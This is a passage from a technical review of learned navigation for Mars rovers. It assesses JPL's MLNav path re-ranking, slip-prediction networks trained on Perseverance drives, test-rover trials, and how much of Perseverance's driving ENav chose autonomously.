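Their simulator also cannot show a rover digging itself into a rut, an important way to get stuck, because the simulated soil resists the wheels but never changes shape. Bouton and colleagues recognised this gap early in the project and propose adding better soil models later. They measured how well the rover climbed but did not run enough drives to give a failure rate. They call the formal validation of such controllers for safety-critical use an important open challenge.

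## Thousands of simulated drives with flight software

The studies of direct steering involve too few drives, or too simple a rover, to put a useful limit on how often a vehicle on Mars would come to harm. Engineers at JPL came much closer by using a network only to re-order ENav's candidate paths. Daftry and colleagues sent a simulated Perseverance across 1,500 computer-generated terrains twice, once with plain ENav and once with MLNav, which adds the network. Because the terrains were identical, differences in the results come almost entirely from the planner. Their work built on a 2020 study in which Abcouwer and colleagues tested a learned ranking rule against one that engineers wrote by hand.

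### The simulator and its terrain

JPL committed to the ENav path planner before most of Perseverance's new surface software existed, so its engineers needed a separate way to test it. *A ROS-based Simulator for Testing the Enhanced Autonomous Navigation* (Toupet, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2020) describes the simulator they built. They wrote ENav in C, as the flight software requires, so that the same code could later move to the rover. The simulator models terrain resembling the candidate landing sites, a rover that settles on its suspension and slips, and the views from the real navigation cameras. It can run many drives in parallel on cloud computers, each on randomly generated terrain, and calculate how often each outcome occurs (a Monte Carlo simulation).

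The simulated drives therefore ran a flight implementation of the planning code on a computer other than the rover's. They give the number of clearance checks, and Daftry and colleagues had to work out separately how long those checks would take on Mars.

They classed terrain as "benign" if it sloped less than 15 degrees and rocks covered at most 7 percent of the ground, and as "complex" if it was steeper or rockier. The 7 percent limit matters because, according to McHenry and colleagues, Curiosity had mostly driven on ground at or below it, while some landing sites considered for Perseverance had continuous areas of 10 to 15 percent. Curiosity's older planner treats the rover as a disk, which needs the same room whichever way it points. At 15 percent rock cover, that simplification cuts the chance of finding a 100-metre path to nearly zero.

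The step from 7 to 15 percent is bigger than it sounds, because large rocks become disproportionately common. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *MarsLab*, describe a newer Mars simulator that places rocks with a standard formula. The share of the ground under rocks at least $D$ metres across is

$$F_k(D) = k\,e^{-(1.79 + 0.152/k)\,D}$$

where $k$ is the total rock cover. For rocks at least 40 cm across, this gives 1.4 percent of the ground when $k$ is 0.07 and 4.9 percent when $k$ is 0.15. Total cover roughly doubles, but cover by rocks of this size more than triples.

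### A ranking rule written by hand

Both ranking rules from 2020 are heuristics, quick estimates that guide a search towards promising options. According to project slides by Abcouwer and colleagues, the hand-made rule first measures the heightmap's gradient at each cell by comparing the heights on either side. It then squares the gradients and gives each cell a weighted sum of the squared values in a ring around it. The ring represents the rover's footprint.

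Squaring makes abrupt steps count far more than gentle slopes. If the ground rises 10 cm from one cell to the next, the squared gradient is 0.01. A 5 cm rise gives 0.0025, so two such steps under the wheels add only half the penalty of a single 10 cm step. The rule's weakness is that its ring has the same shape whichever way the rover faces. A rock on the ring might sit under a wheel at one heading and pass harmlessly between two wheels at another, but the rule gives both headings the same penalty.

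On complex ground, the hand-made rule cut the number of clearance checks by up to 59 percent and the extra distance driven by up to 22 percent, but slightly lowered the success rate. The learned heuristic cut the checks by 76 percent and the extra distance by 31 percent. Most of the saving therefore needed no training, and a gradient map takes far less computing than a neural network. Abcouwer and colleagues still judged the learned heuristic broadly superior because it also had higher success rates.

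### Teaching a network to predict the clearance check

The learned heuristic is a U-Net, a convolutional network originally designed for medical images. Its first layers shrink the heightmap in stages, so that each unit responds to a wider patch of ground. Later layers expand the result back to full size, and extra connections give them fine detail from the earlier layers. The network outputs eight maps of predicted failure probability, one for each heading.

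The training labels came from the clearance check. Daftry and colleagues ran plain ENav on 1,500 synthetic terrains, picked eight heightmaps at random from each drive, and calculated the check's result across each map for all eight headings. This gave 12,000 pairs of heightmaps and results, of which they used 9,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. The network reached 97.8 percent accuracy on the training maps and 95.1 percent on the validation maps.

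The 95.1 percent figure is hard to interpret because Daftry and colleagues do not report what share of cells passes the check. If 90 percent pass, a network that always answered "pass" would score 90 percent. Some of the validation maps probably came from terrains that were also in the training set. Each terrain supplied eight maps and 9,500 is not a multiple of eight, so unless the numbers are rounded, at least one terrain contributed to both sets. With a random split, most terrains would have. The drives are better evidence because the team ran them on a separate set of 1,500 terrains.

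Other network designs did worse on the same maps. SegNet reached 81.7 percent, DeepLabV3+ 82.8 percent and PSPNet 85.2 percent. Daftry and colleagues suspect that bigger networks need more training data, but SegNet, at 110 megabytes, is smaller than their 130-megabyte U-Net.

To rank the paths, the planner adds the network's predictions to ENav's usual cost:

$$C_{\text{total}} = \alpha\, C_{\text{goal}} + \beta\, C_{\text{proxy}}$$

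$C_{\text{goal}}$ is that usual cost, $C_{\text{proxy}}$ is calculated by looking up the predicted failure probabilities along the path, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their relative weight. Suppose path A would take 150 seconds but passes close to a rock, while path B would take 154 seconds over clear ground. Plain ENav tries A first. If the probabilities add up to 1.2 along A and 0.1 along B, and each unit adds ten seconds, the totals become 162 and 155, so MLNav tries B first. If A would have failed, this saves up to 24 clearance checks, the number needed for a full six-metre path.

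### Results on 1,500 terrains

By default, both planners had to run at least 275 checks in each planning cycle before choosing a path. Daftry and colleagues then repeated the trials without that minimum, so each planner took the first path that passed.

| Measure | Terrain | ENav | MLNav | ENav, no minimum | MLNav, no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives that reached the goal (%) | Benign | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
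| | Complex | 69.9 | 72.5 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
| Distance beyond the straight line (%) | Benign | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.95 | 3.3 |
| | Complex | 25.4 | 20.4 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| Clearance checks per cycle | Benign | 275 | 262 | 74 | 39 |
| | Complex | 377 | 283 | 216 | 90 |
| Overthinking: cycles needing more than 275 checks (%) | Benign | 5.3 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| | Complex | 20 | 7.1 | 19 | 6.5 |

On benign ground, ENav's success rate had almost no room to improve. On complex ground, it rose by 2.6 points with re-ranking, which Daftry and colleagues put within the margin of error. Abcouwer and colleagues ran 780 trials per planner on complex ground, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 4.5 points in a sample of that size. There is therefore no clear evidence that re-ranking by itself brought the rover to more of its goals.

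Over the 80-metre drives that Abcouwer and colleagues used, the neural network would cut the extra distance on complex ground from about 20 metres to 16. It also reduced the rate of overthinking by 65 percent, which may matter most in practice because the rover may have to stop and wait during overthinking cycles.

The minimum of 275 checks hides much of the network's effect. On complex ground, MLNav averaged only 8 checks above the minimum, against 102 for ENav, so it could hardly have gone lower. The fairest measure of the network's contribution is the comparison without the minimum, where it cut the checks by 58 percent on complex ground, from 216 to 90, and by 47 percent on benign ground. The 76 percent saving in the 2020 slides matches a fall from 377 to 90, which compares ENav with the minimum to MLNav without it. Much of that saving comes from dropping the minimum, which cuts ENav's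 checks from 377 to 216 without a network.

Ninety checks amount to fewer than four complete paths. The count only measures how soon the planner finds a path that passes, which may not be the best one. It therefore doesn't establish Daftry and colleagues' inference that the network almost always ranks the optimal path near the top.

### Spending the savings on more paths

If MLNav needs fewer checks, it can consider more paths. Daftry and colleagues tried three larger trees, all with the network and no minimum number of checks.

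Adding four options at every branching point of the standard tree increased the number of candidate paths from 1,694 to 4,050. The success rate on complex ground was 73.9 percent with the larger tree, compared with 69.3 percent with the standard one.

Adding another set of 11 arcs to the end of every path extended the plan from six metres to nine, but success on complex ground dropped to 59.9 percent. Daftry and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the stereo map and in the predicted slip, which grow with distance. The clearance check probably adds to the problem, since its allowance for slip grows along the path and one failed position rules out the whole path. A path with a safe first metre can then be rejected because of a doubtful reading nine metres out, although the rover would have replanned several times before getting there. This kind of error makes the rover give up more often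 but does not make it hit more rocks.

The best tree had 11 turns in place, followed by 15 one-metre arcs, 11 two-metre arcs and 7 three-metre arcs, for a total of 12,705 paths. Checking every position on all of them would take about 168,000 checks, or more than half an hour on the rover's type of processor. MLNav averaged 317 checks and reached 78.8 percent of its goals on complex ground. The rise from 69.9 to 78.8 percent is the main result in the project's 2021 poster by Daftry and colleagues.

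That rise is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. Daftry and colleagues give no result for plain ENav with the same tree, so the new tree may account for some or most of the improvement. The higher success rate also eliminated the savings in checks. The average of 317 is below the 377 that ENav needed with its minimum, but well above the 216 it needed without it.

### Two drives on Martian ground

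Daftry and colleagues also rebuilt parts of two real drives in the simulator. They had few drives to choose from, because Perseverance usually sends back only the last two sets of images from drives that people plan, and it had driven fully autonomously only 17 times when they wrote the paper. On sol 122, in the final test of ENav, it drove about 30 metres towards a goal that engineers had deliberately placed behind a rock, and it sent every image to Earth. Sol 178 was a harder drive along a ridge and up a slope, and they could rebuild only about the last 15 metres of it.

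MLNav used the mixed-length tree with no minimum. It reduced the number of checks per cycle from ENav's 284 to 42.7 on sol 122, a factor of 6.7, and from 271 to 28.3 on sol 178, a factor of 9.6. The "10x reduction" in the 2022 paper's abstract is the larger of these two factors, rounded up.

Even the smaller factor overstates the network's contribution. ENav's averages of 284 and 271 checks are so close to 275 that it was evidently running with the minimum. On the synthetic benign terrains, removing the minimum cut ENav's checks from 275 to 74 without any network. If removing it has the same effect on Martian terrain, the network and its new tree cut the checks by a factor of about two.

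Overthinking fell from 8.3 to 4.2 percent on sol 122 and from 5.6 percent to zero on sol 178. The drives were short, and these percentages are consistent with very small counts, such as a drop from two planning cycles to one out of 24 on sol 122 and from one to none out of 18 on sol 178. The improvement on each sol may therefore be a single cycle. Path length barely changed, and MLNav's path was slightly longer on sol 178.

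Encouragingly, the network's rankings worked on real Martian terrain even though it had trained only on synthetic terrain the team made before the landing. But both stretches are considered benign, and ENav had completed both on Mars, so the result doesn't show whether MLNav could cross Martian terrain where ENav fails.

### Seconds on a flight processor

Daftry and colleagues measured an average of 12 milliseconds per clearance check on a RAD750, the type of processor that runs ENav on Perseverance. At that speed, ENav's 377 checks on complex ground take 4.5 seconds and MLNav's 90 take 1.1 seconds, a difference of 3.4 seconds per cycle. If ENav also runs without its minimum, the difference shrinks to about 1.5 seconds.

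They timed the network on a different machine, a Jetson TX2, which is a small computer board with a graphics processor. It stood in for a more powerful space processor that NASA was developing. One pass took 125 milliseconds. No single computer ran both parts of the planner, so the saving in seconds combines times for the checks on a slow processor with times for the network on a fast one.

The network would be far slower on the RAD750. At four bytes per weight, its 130 megabytes hold about 32 million weights, and a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions on the map. Even with only 100 positions per weight, one pass would take 3.2 billion multiplications. The processor executes 266 million instructions per second and spends half of them on housekeeping, so the pass would take at least 24 seconds and save only one or two seconds. The rover's image co-processor could not run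 the network instead, since McHenry and colleagues note that image processing already fills nearly all of its programmable chip.

A faster computer also speeds up the clearance checks, so the network saves less time. Without the minimum, the network saves 126 checks per cycle on complex ground. If a future processor completes each check in less than about one millisecond, those 126 checks take less time than the 125 milliseconds the network needs. MLNav would then save computing time only if engineers also made the network faster, which Daftry and colleagues had not yet tried to do.

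Perseverance plans while it drives, so shorter planning times do not always make it faster. It needs at least 24 seconds to drive one metre, and path selection gets only part of that time because it must wait for the latest visual odometry result. If path selection finishes in the time available, finishing sooner does not speed up the drive. Abcouwer and colleagues therefore described their time savings as theoretical.

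### How much a clean record proves

Daftry and colleagues call the absence of safety violations in their trials their paper's most significant result. The design should prevent such violations, but the trials also tested the clearance check against simulated slip and imperfect maps.

A clean record still leaves room for failures too rare to have turned up. The 95 percent limit on the failure rate after $n$ clean drives, $p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, has a simpler form when $n$ is large. Because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ for small $p$, it becomes

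$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With $n$ = 1,500, the failure rate is below 0.2 percent, or one drive in 500. For complex ground alone, the upper limit is higher, at roughly 0.4 percent per drive if about 780 of the terrains were complex.

Daftry and colleagues ran seven versions of the planner on the same 1,500 terrains, so counting all 10,500 drives to claim a limit of 0.03 percent would be a mistake. If those terrains happened not to include a rare trap, none of the seven versions could have encountered it.

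The limit of 0.2 percent looks different over a whole mission. Perseverance has driven itself for about 41 km, which is roughly 500 drives of 80 metres. If each carried a 0.2 percent risk, the chance of at least one violation over the mission would be

$$1 - 0.998^{500} \approx 63\%$$

The true rate may be far lower, and the clearance check gives good reason to expect that it is, but 1,500 drives are too few to show it. To bring the limit for 500 drives down to 1 percent, the engineers would have to show that the rate is below 0.002 percent per drive, which would take about 150,000 clean drives on fresh terrains.

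More simulated drives would tighten the limit only for the simulator's own terrains. According to the 2020 slides, the training terrains had rock cover of 7 to 15 percent and slopes of up to 20 degrees. The same slides list rockier places on Mars, including the Mars Pathfinder landing site, with 19 percent rock cover, and Bonneville, which Spirit visited, with 27 percent. If a sand trap behaves differently from the simulator's slip model, or the simulator omits a hazard, no number of simulated drives will reveal the problem.

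### Work since 2022

Daftry and colleagues planned to demonstrate MLNav next on a test rover. The project's stated aim was level 4 on NASA's nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning that a component works in the laboratory. According to JPL, ENav was still choosing Perseverance's path in December 2025.

The closest successor is the terrain-scoring system of Chiu and colleagues, which also works inside ENav but does not build on MLNav. *Neural Radiance Maps for Extraterrestrial Navigation and Path Planning* (2026) cites the JPL work, but it describes the 2022 network as learning from human drivers' examples, when its training labels came from the clearance check. The 2026 paper's simulated test ran each approach only three times. Even if all three runs had succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 63 percent.

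Outside researchers cannot easily repeat the JPL trials because ENav's simulator is not openly available, according to a survey of Mars rover simulators by Kim and colleagues. Their own simulator is open and includes a model of Perseverance. They have used it to test how well a rover can work out its position and recognise places, but not yet to compare path planners.

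## Tests on real terrain data and on test rovers

Daftry and colleagues rebuilt two of Perseverance's drives from real images, but the rover was still simulated. Researchers can make tests more realistic in two ways. They can test a network on data that a rover recorded on Mars, which captures real Martian ground and camera noise but covers only the places where the rover went. They can also run the network on a test rover on Earth, where a bad command has physical effects, although the ground only imitates that of Mars.

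### Where simulators and real ground differ

Bouton and colleagues built their simulated rock fields from rigid rectangular blocks that stuck out of the ground by roughly 10 to 30 cm. Real rocks have irregular faces and can roll, but the physical rover still crossed a real rock field, even when rocks shifted beneath it. The team credits the force sensors above the wheels, which gave the network the actual forces at each wheel. They still expect weaker performance on rock shapes and combinations that were left out of training.

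An error in simulated rock size can matter more. *Neural Radiance Maps for Extraterrestrial Navigation and Path Planning* describes a planner that uses a 3D map of the area, stored in a neural network trained on simulated drone images. When the rover's cameras find a rock field, the planner penalizes similar-looking ground nearby and plans a route around the field. The researchers compared this planner with one that kept to its original route. With rocks 20 to 40 cm across, the fixed-route planner got stuck in all three runs. With rocks 10 to 20 cm across, it drove through the field, hitting some of them. A simulator that showed the larger rocks at half their true size would therefore have missed the hazard that stopped the rover.

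The new planner went around the field in both cases, but the tests were simulated and the rover drove at 3.5 metres per second, about 80 times Perseverance's top speed. The planner's map of an area 100 by 300 metres takes up 248 megabytes, nearly twice as much as MLNav's network. The researchers left trials with a real rover to future work.

**Soil.** The simulator that Bouton and colleagues used calculates the pressure $p$ with which soil supports a wheel from the depth $z$ to which the wheel has sunk:

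$$p = \left(\frac{k_c}{b} + k_\varphi\right) z^n$$

Here $b$ is the width of the wheel, and $k_c$, $k_\varphi$ and the sinkage exponent $n$ describe the soil. The team measured how hard the real wheels could pull on dry sand and found that the published value of $n$, 1.1, gave a poor match. Raising $n$ to 1.9 and changing two other soil properties gave a much better one. At a depth of 2 cm, the published exponent gives a pressure of about 73 kilopascals and the fitted one about 3. The team suspects that the equation misrepresents the wheel rather than the sand, because it assumes a rigid wheel and their rover's wheels are flexible steel mesh. For most of the training they then used unadjusted published values for an artificial Martian sand, because they wanted plausible behaviour rather than exact forces.

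Moisture also makes real sand behave differently from the simulated soil, and its effect is hard to predict. The controller of Bouton and colleagues fell 43 percent short of the expected distance on a slope of dry sand but only 30 percent short on wet sand, which holds together better. In *Explore Where It Matters*, the same rover tried to climb damp sand under a different learned system and got stuck in its own ruts, because the sand kept the shape of the wheel tracks.

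Orsula and colleagues found that their rover was less accurate when they trained its controller to also use a small depth image from an onboard camera. At 15 cm per second, their best controller strayed 3.3 cm from its target and pointed 1.9 degrees off, using exact positions from cameras around the hall. The version with the depth image had errors of 9.2 cm and 6.5 degrees. The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to the difference between the simulated depth images, which were clean, and the real ones, which had noise and large gaps on the gravel.

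Assumptions about geometry also cause failures. Ku and colleagues' system projects camera images onto flat ground, and in one type of failure it treated a slope as a cliff.

Orsula and colleagues' simulator added a fixed error to the rover's position and heading in each attempt, plus a little jitter. A real rover's position error grows as it drives, because small errors in visual odometry add up. Training only with errors of constant size does not expose a network to this growth. According to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*, growing uncertainty about position limited Perseverance's longest self-driven stretch to 699.9 metres, before JPL gave the rover a way to work out its own location.

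Orsula and colleagues tried smoothing their best controller's commands, which were so jerky that they would wear out a rover on a long mission. One filter calculated each command from the last nine, which span about a third of a second. It raised the position error at 15 cm per second from 3.3 to 5.0 cm, and at 25 cm per second the rover lost the target. A simpler filter over five commands cut the jerkiness by 67 percent and added less than 1 cm of error. Smoothing delays the rover's response, and a slow computer does the same, so a network that steers well on a laboratory machine may fail on a flight processor even if it produces identical outputs.

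### The same learned system in simulation and on sand

*Explore Where It Matters* tests one learned system on both a simulated and a physical ERNEST rover. The system's network predicts the next five seconds of sensor readings from the last five seconds and a proposed series of commands. Twice a second, a planner tries many series of commands on the network, combines the most promising ones and executes the first step. During the drive, the system adjusts about 328,000 of the network's parameters to correct the prediction errors that most affect the rover's progress. The planner scores commands higher if the network probably predicts their results badly, because the network learns the most from them.

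The researchers deliberately prepared the system poorly. One version trained without slopes, and another trained only on slopes so firm that it never needed to move its suspension. In simulation, each version had ten attempts at a 20-degree slope of loose, dry sand, and the researchers repeated this 100 times with different random numbers. On the fifth attempt, the version trained without slopes succeeded in 91 percent of the repeats, and the version trained on firm slopes succeeded in 89 percent.

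The physical rover then attempted a 15-degree slope of damp sand. The version trained on firm slopes reached the top on its third attempt, and the version trained without slopes did so on its fifth. The earlier attempts ended with the rover stuck in a rut or outside the test area.

The simulated and real results are similar, but they do not measure the gap between simulation and reality, because the real slope was gentler and damper than the simulated one and each version attempted it only once. Each succeeded, but one success in one attempt is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with any true success rate above 5 percent.

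The method also has to go through failed attempts before it succeeds. On Earth, someone can lift a rover out of a rut and let it try again, but on Mars the first failure could end the mission. Guarantees are harder to give too, because the network keeps changing. Engineers can test the version that leaves Earth, but the rover is using a slightly different one after its first step on Mars.

*Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* (2023) gives a cleaner pair of success rates, although for a tracked robot and not a planetary rover. The robot drove through a narrow gap in 63.3 percent of 30 simulated attempts and 40.0 percent of 15 real ones. When a person chose when to start the gap manoeuvre, the rates were 93.3 and 73.3 percent. Both versions did at least 20 points worse in the real tests, but the samples are small. If the automatic version were equally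 good in both settings, chance would still produce a drop this large about one time in eight.

In many of the real-world failures, the robot caught on the door frame and its tracks slid. Performance also dropped in simulation when the researchers replaced the perfect map with one that the robot's software built, so some of the loss comes from perception rather than the physics of contact.

### From terrain types to measured slip

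Earlier networks, such as SPOC, told sand from bedrock by appearance. AI4MARS, a dataset for training such networks, has about 35,000 images from Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity and some 326,000 terrain labels. Chiu and colleagues point out that these labels describe how the ground looks, not how a rover moved over it. Someone still has to decide how dangerous "sand" is, and two patches of sand can differ greatly in grip.

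In *MAARS*, Ono, Rothrock and colleagues (2019) went beyond classifying terrain types to predict slip and energy use on the ground ahead. One of their networks estimated soil properties from images, and a model of wheels on soil used those estimates to calculate the predictions. They tested this on the Athena rover in JPL's Mars Yard, an outdoor proving ground. They also ran SPOC on a smartphone chip and on an emulator of a planned space computer, cutting three navigation images into 176 tiles, or about 59 per image. Perseverance takes 24 seconds to drive a metre at top speed, so a computer would have to process a tile about every 0.4 seconds to classify one image in that time.

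Chiu and colleagues dropped terrain types altogether and used Perseverance's own driving as the source of labels. Their dataset covers about 500 sols, 45 km and 43,000 greyscale images. The rover photographed the ground once per metre, and about eight times a second it recorded its position, tilt, acceleration and suspension angles. The slip label uses the positions from wheel odometry ($p_w$) and visual odometry ($p_v$):

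$$S = \frac{\lVert p_w - p_v \rVert}{d_w}$$

where $d_w$ is the distance the wheels should have covered. Sideways drift counts too. If the rover advances the full metre but slides 0.3 metres downhill, its slip is 0.3. By projecting the wheel tracks back into the earlier images, the researchers could link the appearance of each patch of ground to the slip that followed.

### How the slip model works

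The model has three parts. The first, DINOv2, is a large network that other researchers had trained on ordinary images. It turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, and Chiu and colleagues did not change its weights. The second is a transformer, a network that relates each part of its input to the others, with about 5 million weights. It changes the lists so that patches of ground with similar slip have similar lists. The third is a small network that predicts slip from each list.

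The obvious way to train such a model is to make it predict the slip value directly. That works poorly here because Perseverance seldom slipped much. A model that predicts low slip everywhere has a small average error. Chiu and colleagues instead trained the transformer to put patches in order. For a patch $i$ and a partner $j$, it minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{\ell_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in S_{ij}} e^{\ell_{ik}} + \sum_m e^{\ell_{im}}}$$

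Here $\ell$ measures how similar two patches' lists are. The set $S_{ij}$ contains $j$ and every other patch whose slip differs from $i$'s by at least as much as $j$'s does, and $m$ runs over ground that the drivers or ENav avoided, such as rocks and sand ripples. Suppose three patches have slips of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.30. The loss for the first two is small only if the first patch's list is more similar to the second's than to the third's or to those of avoided ground.

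Slip depends on the rover's tilt as well as the surface, so a further training objective matches the images of each metre of track with the tilt, acceleration, slip and suspension readings from the same metre. When the researchers removed this objective, the model became much worse at ordering driven ground by slip, and its rank correlation (1 for a perfect order, 0 for none) fell from 0.721 to 0.316. Removing the ordering objective barely changed the correlation, to 0.703, but made the model worse at telling hazards from safe ground. The ordering objective probably helps mainly through its comparison with avoided ground.

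The final network predicts three values for each pixel: the median slip $q_{50}$, and the levels $q_{10}$ and $q_{90}$, below which slip should fall 10 and 90 percent of the time. The hazard score is

$$\max(q_{50},\; q_{90} - q_{10})$$

A sand ripple with slip predictions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 scores 0.3 because its median is high. A boulder with predictions of 0, 0.1 and 0.6 scores 0.6 because its range is wide. The model therefore rates ground as dangerous when it predicts high slip or when its predictions are uncertain.

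The score does not capture rare disasters, however. Suppose that 95 of every 100 stretches of a type of sand give a slip of 0.05 and the other five trap the rover. All three predicted values would then be about 0.05, and so would the median, while the range would be close to zero. A perfectly trained model would therefore give this sand a score of about 0.05 and mark it as good ground, even though its 5% chance of trapping the rover would be unacceptable to a mission with zero tolerance for getting stuck.

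### What 35 held-out sols show

Chiu and colleagues left 35 sols of driving out of the training data and tested the model on them. They labelled a pixel unsafe if its slip was above the 90th percentile or if it was part of a rock that stuck out of the ground.

The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen unsafe pixel higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. The model reached 0.874, compared with 0.816 for the best rival method, which predicts a value directly.

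AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, but a planner needs one. At the threshold Chiu and colleagues report, precision (the share of alarms that were right) was 0.835 and recall (the share of unsafe pixels flagged) was 0.695. For every 1,000 unsafe pixels, the model missed about 305 and raised about 137 false alarms on safe pixels. A lower threshold would catch more hazards, but the rover would take more detours.

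A rover may still avoid a patch of sand when the model misses some of its pixels, because the patch covers many pixels and ENav averages the scores across each map cell. If misses were independent, the chance of missing all ten pixels in a small patch would be less than one in 100,000, but the model is likely to miss them together because they look alike.

The recall figure also combines two kinds of hazard, rocks and slippery ground. ENav's clearance check already detects large rocks, so the model is most useful for detecting slip. A model that found nearly all the rocks but missed most of the slippery ground could still have a recall of 0.7. The rank correlation of 0.721 is better evidence about slip, because the researchers calculated it only on ground that the wheels had crossed.

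### The ground that the rover avoided

The recorded drives contain few severe cases because human drivers steered Perseverance away from deep sand and ENav steered it around rocks. The highest slip in the example images that Chiu and colleagues show is 0.3, on a dune. Their "unsafe" threshold therefore marks roughly the most slippery tenth of the ground that the rover crossed successfully. The data include no case of the rover getting permanently stuck, as Spirit did.

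The held-out sols have the same bias as the training sols, so a good score on them cannot show how the model would rate a real trap. Using ground the drivers avoided as examples of bad terrain only partly solves the problem, because the model learns the drivers' judgement about rocks and ripples, including their mistakes. If soft soil looks harmless to the drivers, they will not avoid it, and it will not appear among the bad examples.

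Using the model could also change which ground the rover meets. If drivers who trust the scores stopped marking sand by hand, the rover would leave the conditions in which the 0.874 applies. Some harder ground is entering the record, since Maimone and colleagues report that Perseverance has climbed steep, fractured slopes with raised limits on tilt and slip since September 2024. But engineers cannot send the only rover of its kind into traps to collect examples of severe slip, so test rovers on Earth are the obvious source.

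### Trials on test rovers

Chiu and colleagues tested their model on a test rover with the same wheels and suspension design as Perseverance and similar cameras. The rover ran a modified copy of the flight software, including ENav. The team had trained the model only on images from Mars and did not adjust it for Earth. In photographs of the trial, the rover drives around several boulders.

The drives show that the parts work together and that the model can pick out rocks in a place that looks different from Mars. They provide little evidence about slip because the team drove mainly on flat ground. The obstacles were large rocks, which plain ENav can already avoid by their shape. Chiu and colleagues do not report the number of drives or a failure rate, and they do not compare the results with plain ENav on the same course.

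The rover's small onboard computer was too weak to run the network, so it sent each image to a separate machine with a graphics processor and received the hazard scores back. The network's version of DINOv2 has about 300 million weights and uses nearly all of them for every patch of 14 × 14 pixels. Even a small image of 450 × 450 pixels has about 1,000 patches and so requires some 300 billion multiplications, which would take Perseverance's main processor more than half an hour. A mission would need a much faster computer or a much smaller network.

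In March 2026, JPL drove the ERNEST rover about 26 km in 37 hours of driving in California's Colorado Desert (JPL, *NASA Testing Advanced Capabilities for Moon, Mars Rovers*, 2026). Its average speed was about 19 cm per second, more than four times Perseverance's top speed. The team also drove it at dusk, at dawn and at night to imitate the long shadows near the Moon's poles (JPL, *Desert Field Test With NASA Advanced Rover Prototype*, 2026). JPL gives no separate results for those conditions.

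JPL used the 26 km desert drive to test navigation software for a possible long-range lunar mission. It does not describe that software as learned, so the drive should not be counted as evidence for a learned planner. ERNEST's learned skill is getting over obstacles, which JPL tested on courses in the Mars Yard. A project to combine the learned obstacle skills with long-range navigation is only starting.

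Engineers followed the rover through the desert and intervened as little as possible, but JPL does not say how often they did. Even with no interventions, 26 km of driving would show only, at 95 percent confidence, that the rover needs help less than about once every 9 km on similar ground. Perseverance, which uses a conventional planner, has driven itself more than 36 km without getting permanently stuck.

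## What the record on Mars and in orbit shows

On 11 October 2026, a drive of 91.31 metres took Perseverance past Opportunity's lifetime total of 45.16 km. Opportunity took almost 15 years to cover that distance and Perseverance five and a half, according to collectSPACE. Both rovers drove under conditions that test yards on Earth don't reproduce, such as Martian soil, a flight computer and no possibility of rescue.

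A neural network on Earth planned the route for two of the drives, in December 2025. ENav or human drivers chose the path for all the rest, so the record is mostly indirect evidence about learned planners. It indicates the failure rate a learned planner would have to match and the hazards it would meet. The record for neural networks consists of only those two drives and a few experiments in orbit.

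### Who chose the path

Perseverance's commanded driving totalled 42.3 km by sol 1710 (11 December 2025), and Maimone and colleagues write that the rover did over 90 percent of this autonomously. But in their table of driving modes, AVOID_ALL, the mode in which ENav finds its own way around obstacles, accounts for only 31,857 metres, or 75.28 percent.

The two figures use different definitions. Verma, Maimone and colleagues, in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, count three kinds of driving as autonomous. Their breakdown for the first 1,265 sols shows what each kind contributes:

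| Driving mode | What the rover did | Distance (m) | Share (%) | Counted as autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL | Mapped the terrain and drove around hazards | 22,332 | 75.08 | Yes |
| GUARDED | Mapped the terrain and stopped at hazards | 180 | 0.61 | Yes |
| UNGUARDED, with mapping | Mapped the terrain but followed the drivers' path regardless | 4,554 | 15.31 | Yes |
| UNGUARDED, without mapping | Followed the drivers' path | 2,721 | 9.15 | No |

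The first three rows add up to 91 percent. In the third, the software was running, but a person had chosen the path and the map could not change it. The 90 percent figure is therefore the share of the journey that the self-driving software processed, while ENav steered 75 percent of the journey. If the 75 percent share has held since December 2025, ENav chose the path for about 34 of the 45.22 km, always within the zones the drivers had marked.

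The total distance also depends on how it is measured. IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed a Marathon on Mars* gives 39.96 km for 11 December 2025, the same date as the 42.3 km figure. The rover did not pass 42.195 km until June 2026, according to JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026). The 42.3 km figure is the distance commanded, which includes wheel motion lost to slip, so slip probably explains at least part of the 2.3 km gap.

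Earlier rovers drove themselves far less. Spirit and Opportunity used their AutoNav for about 5 percent of their distance, and IEEE Spectrum gives 6.2 percent for Curiosity. Slow computing was one reason. JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* describes another for Curiosity, whose AutoNav did not avoid the small, sharp rocks that began to punch holes in its wheels early in the mission. A planner can meet its guarantee about large rocks and still wear out the vehicle on small ones. JPL gave Perseverance sturdier wheels as well as better software.

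### Ground that ENav could not cross

Perseverance's engineers use the word "fault" for any unplanned interruption of a movement command, so a long list of faults does not necessarily mean the rover was in danger. Verma and colleagues expect every AutoNav drive to end in a fault because the rover drives until its time runs out. They also regard most "no path" faults as normal, since the rover has correctly stopped rather than cross an obstacle that nobody knew about.

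ENav took over much of the route-finding in a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. The rover drove 759 metres through the field, 46 percent more than the straight route of 520 metres, which included two stops at boulders. NASA attributes much of the extra distance to AutoNav steering around rocks that orbital images did not show. In JPL's simulations, plain ENav's paths on complex terrain were 25 percent longer than the straight line.

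ENav did worse on the ground the rover reached on sol 1096, in March 2024. For about two months it could not find a usable path, and human drivers planned each drive only as far as they could see. Those 35 drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for the drives that used AutoNav. Rocks were closer together there, and ENav rejected any slope above 16 degrees, a limit engineers had based on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand.

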